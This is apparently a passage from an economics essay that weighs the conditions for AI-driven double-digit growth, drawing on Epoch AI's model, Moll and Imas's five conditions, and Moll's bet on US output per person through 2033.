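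Epoch AI also tested less favorable settings, in which nobody changes jobs, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and companies capture only part of the value of their research. Under these settings, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation. This version is more believable than the default one. Epoch AI concludes that near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify, and the model supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular date.

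### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that a slightly extended version of Solow's model, with harmless-looking numbers, can produce explosive growth. But they doubt its assumptions will hold within 10 to 15 years, and they reject predictions like that of Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Readers can check each of their five conditions against the calculations above.

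Fast automation across the whole economy is the hardest condition to meet. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years leaves output 3.1 times as high as ordinary growth of 2 percent would. To close that gap, AI would have to take over an extra 43 percent of people's work if σ is 0.5, or 55 percent if it is 0.3, even if displaced workers move to other work and capital keeps up. Including the ordinary pace of automation, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by 5.5 to 7 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent since 1950. Automating most cognitive work would nearly be enough, but only if a large part of the workforce found manual jobs. Capable robots would make the condition much easier to meet.

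For growth to stay fast, people must also keep spending on what machines make. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that as people get richer they will spend more on a "relational sector", where part of the value is that a human provides the service. Suppose such services start at 20 percent of spending and their output never grows, while the output of everything else grows by 20 percent a year. Total growth then starts at 16 percent. With σ at 0.5, spending shifts toward the human services, and growth falls to 12 percent after five years and 8 percent after ten. One reply is that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, mostly because inventors keep giving them new things to buy. If that continues, growth stays near 16 percent.

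A third condition is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. The economist Diane Coyle complains in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that most studies of AI examine how far it can raise productivity and few examine what the extra productivity is for. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that if owners only ever built more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

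For a time, however, investment can supply the demand for new machines. GDP counts a robot bought by a factory just as it counts a refrigerator bought by a household. Some owners may want wealth for its own sake, a possibility that Imas and Trammell discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Rivalry between countries could also keep investment high. If two economies of equal size could grow at the fast rates above, one that reinvested everything would be about twice as large after two years as one that reinvested half.

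People are also a long way from having everything they want. A reviewer of Davidson's report took $4 billion a year, roughly the growth of Bill Gates's fortune in 2017–18, as an upper limit on what one person could consume. At 30 percent annual growth, the world's average income would take 46 years to reach that level. Another reviewer suggested that people might use higher productivity to work less rather than produce more. That could slow growth while output still depends on human work, but not once machines do all the work.

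Cyberattacks, the subject of the fourth condition, would have to be extremely destructive to slow growth much. In the AK formula, destroying 1 percent of the capital stock each year lowers growth by one percentage point. Reducing growth from 15 to 10 percent would therefore take annual losses of 5 percent, or almost $6 trillion for the US capital stock in the Anthropic Institute's model. An attack that only stops production for a week causes a one-time loss of 2 percent of a year's output. The larger danger is probably that attacks could lead firms to stop trusting AI workers with important equipment.

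The fifth and last condition is explosive technological progress from automated research. This is unnecessary if the first condition holds completely, because the input-output calculation gives a fully automated economy growth of 38 percent or more with no new technology. An economy that still needs people for much of its work would probably need such progress to reach double-digit growth.

Double-digit growth can look less likely than it is if its conditions are treated as independent. Five independent conditions with a 60 percent chance each would all hold only 8 percent of the time. But the conditions for double-digit growth are linked, because AI good enough to automate most of the economy would probably also speed up research and attract investment. Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar warning about their own list of objections, several of which depend on σ.

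*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of Moll's bet. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll and Ho lose if US output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession does not count, because the comparison is with the previous peak, but a single exceptional year is enough. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent in 2029, would come very close to the threshold after subtracting population growth.

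At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet at the same odds between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, on whether world output or energy use will rise 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. The odds are only a rough guide to the bettors' beliefs. Those who bet on explosive growth and win are paid in a much richer world, where a few thousand dollars may matter less, so they may want better odds than their beliefs alone would require.
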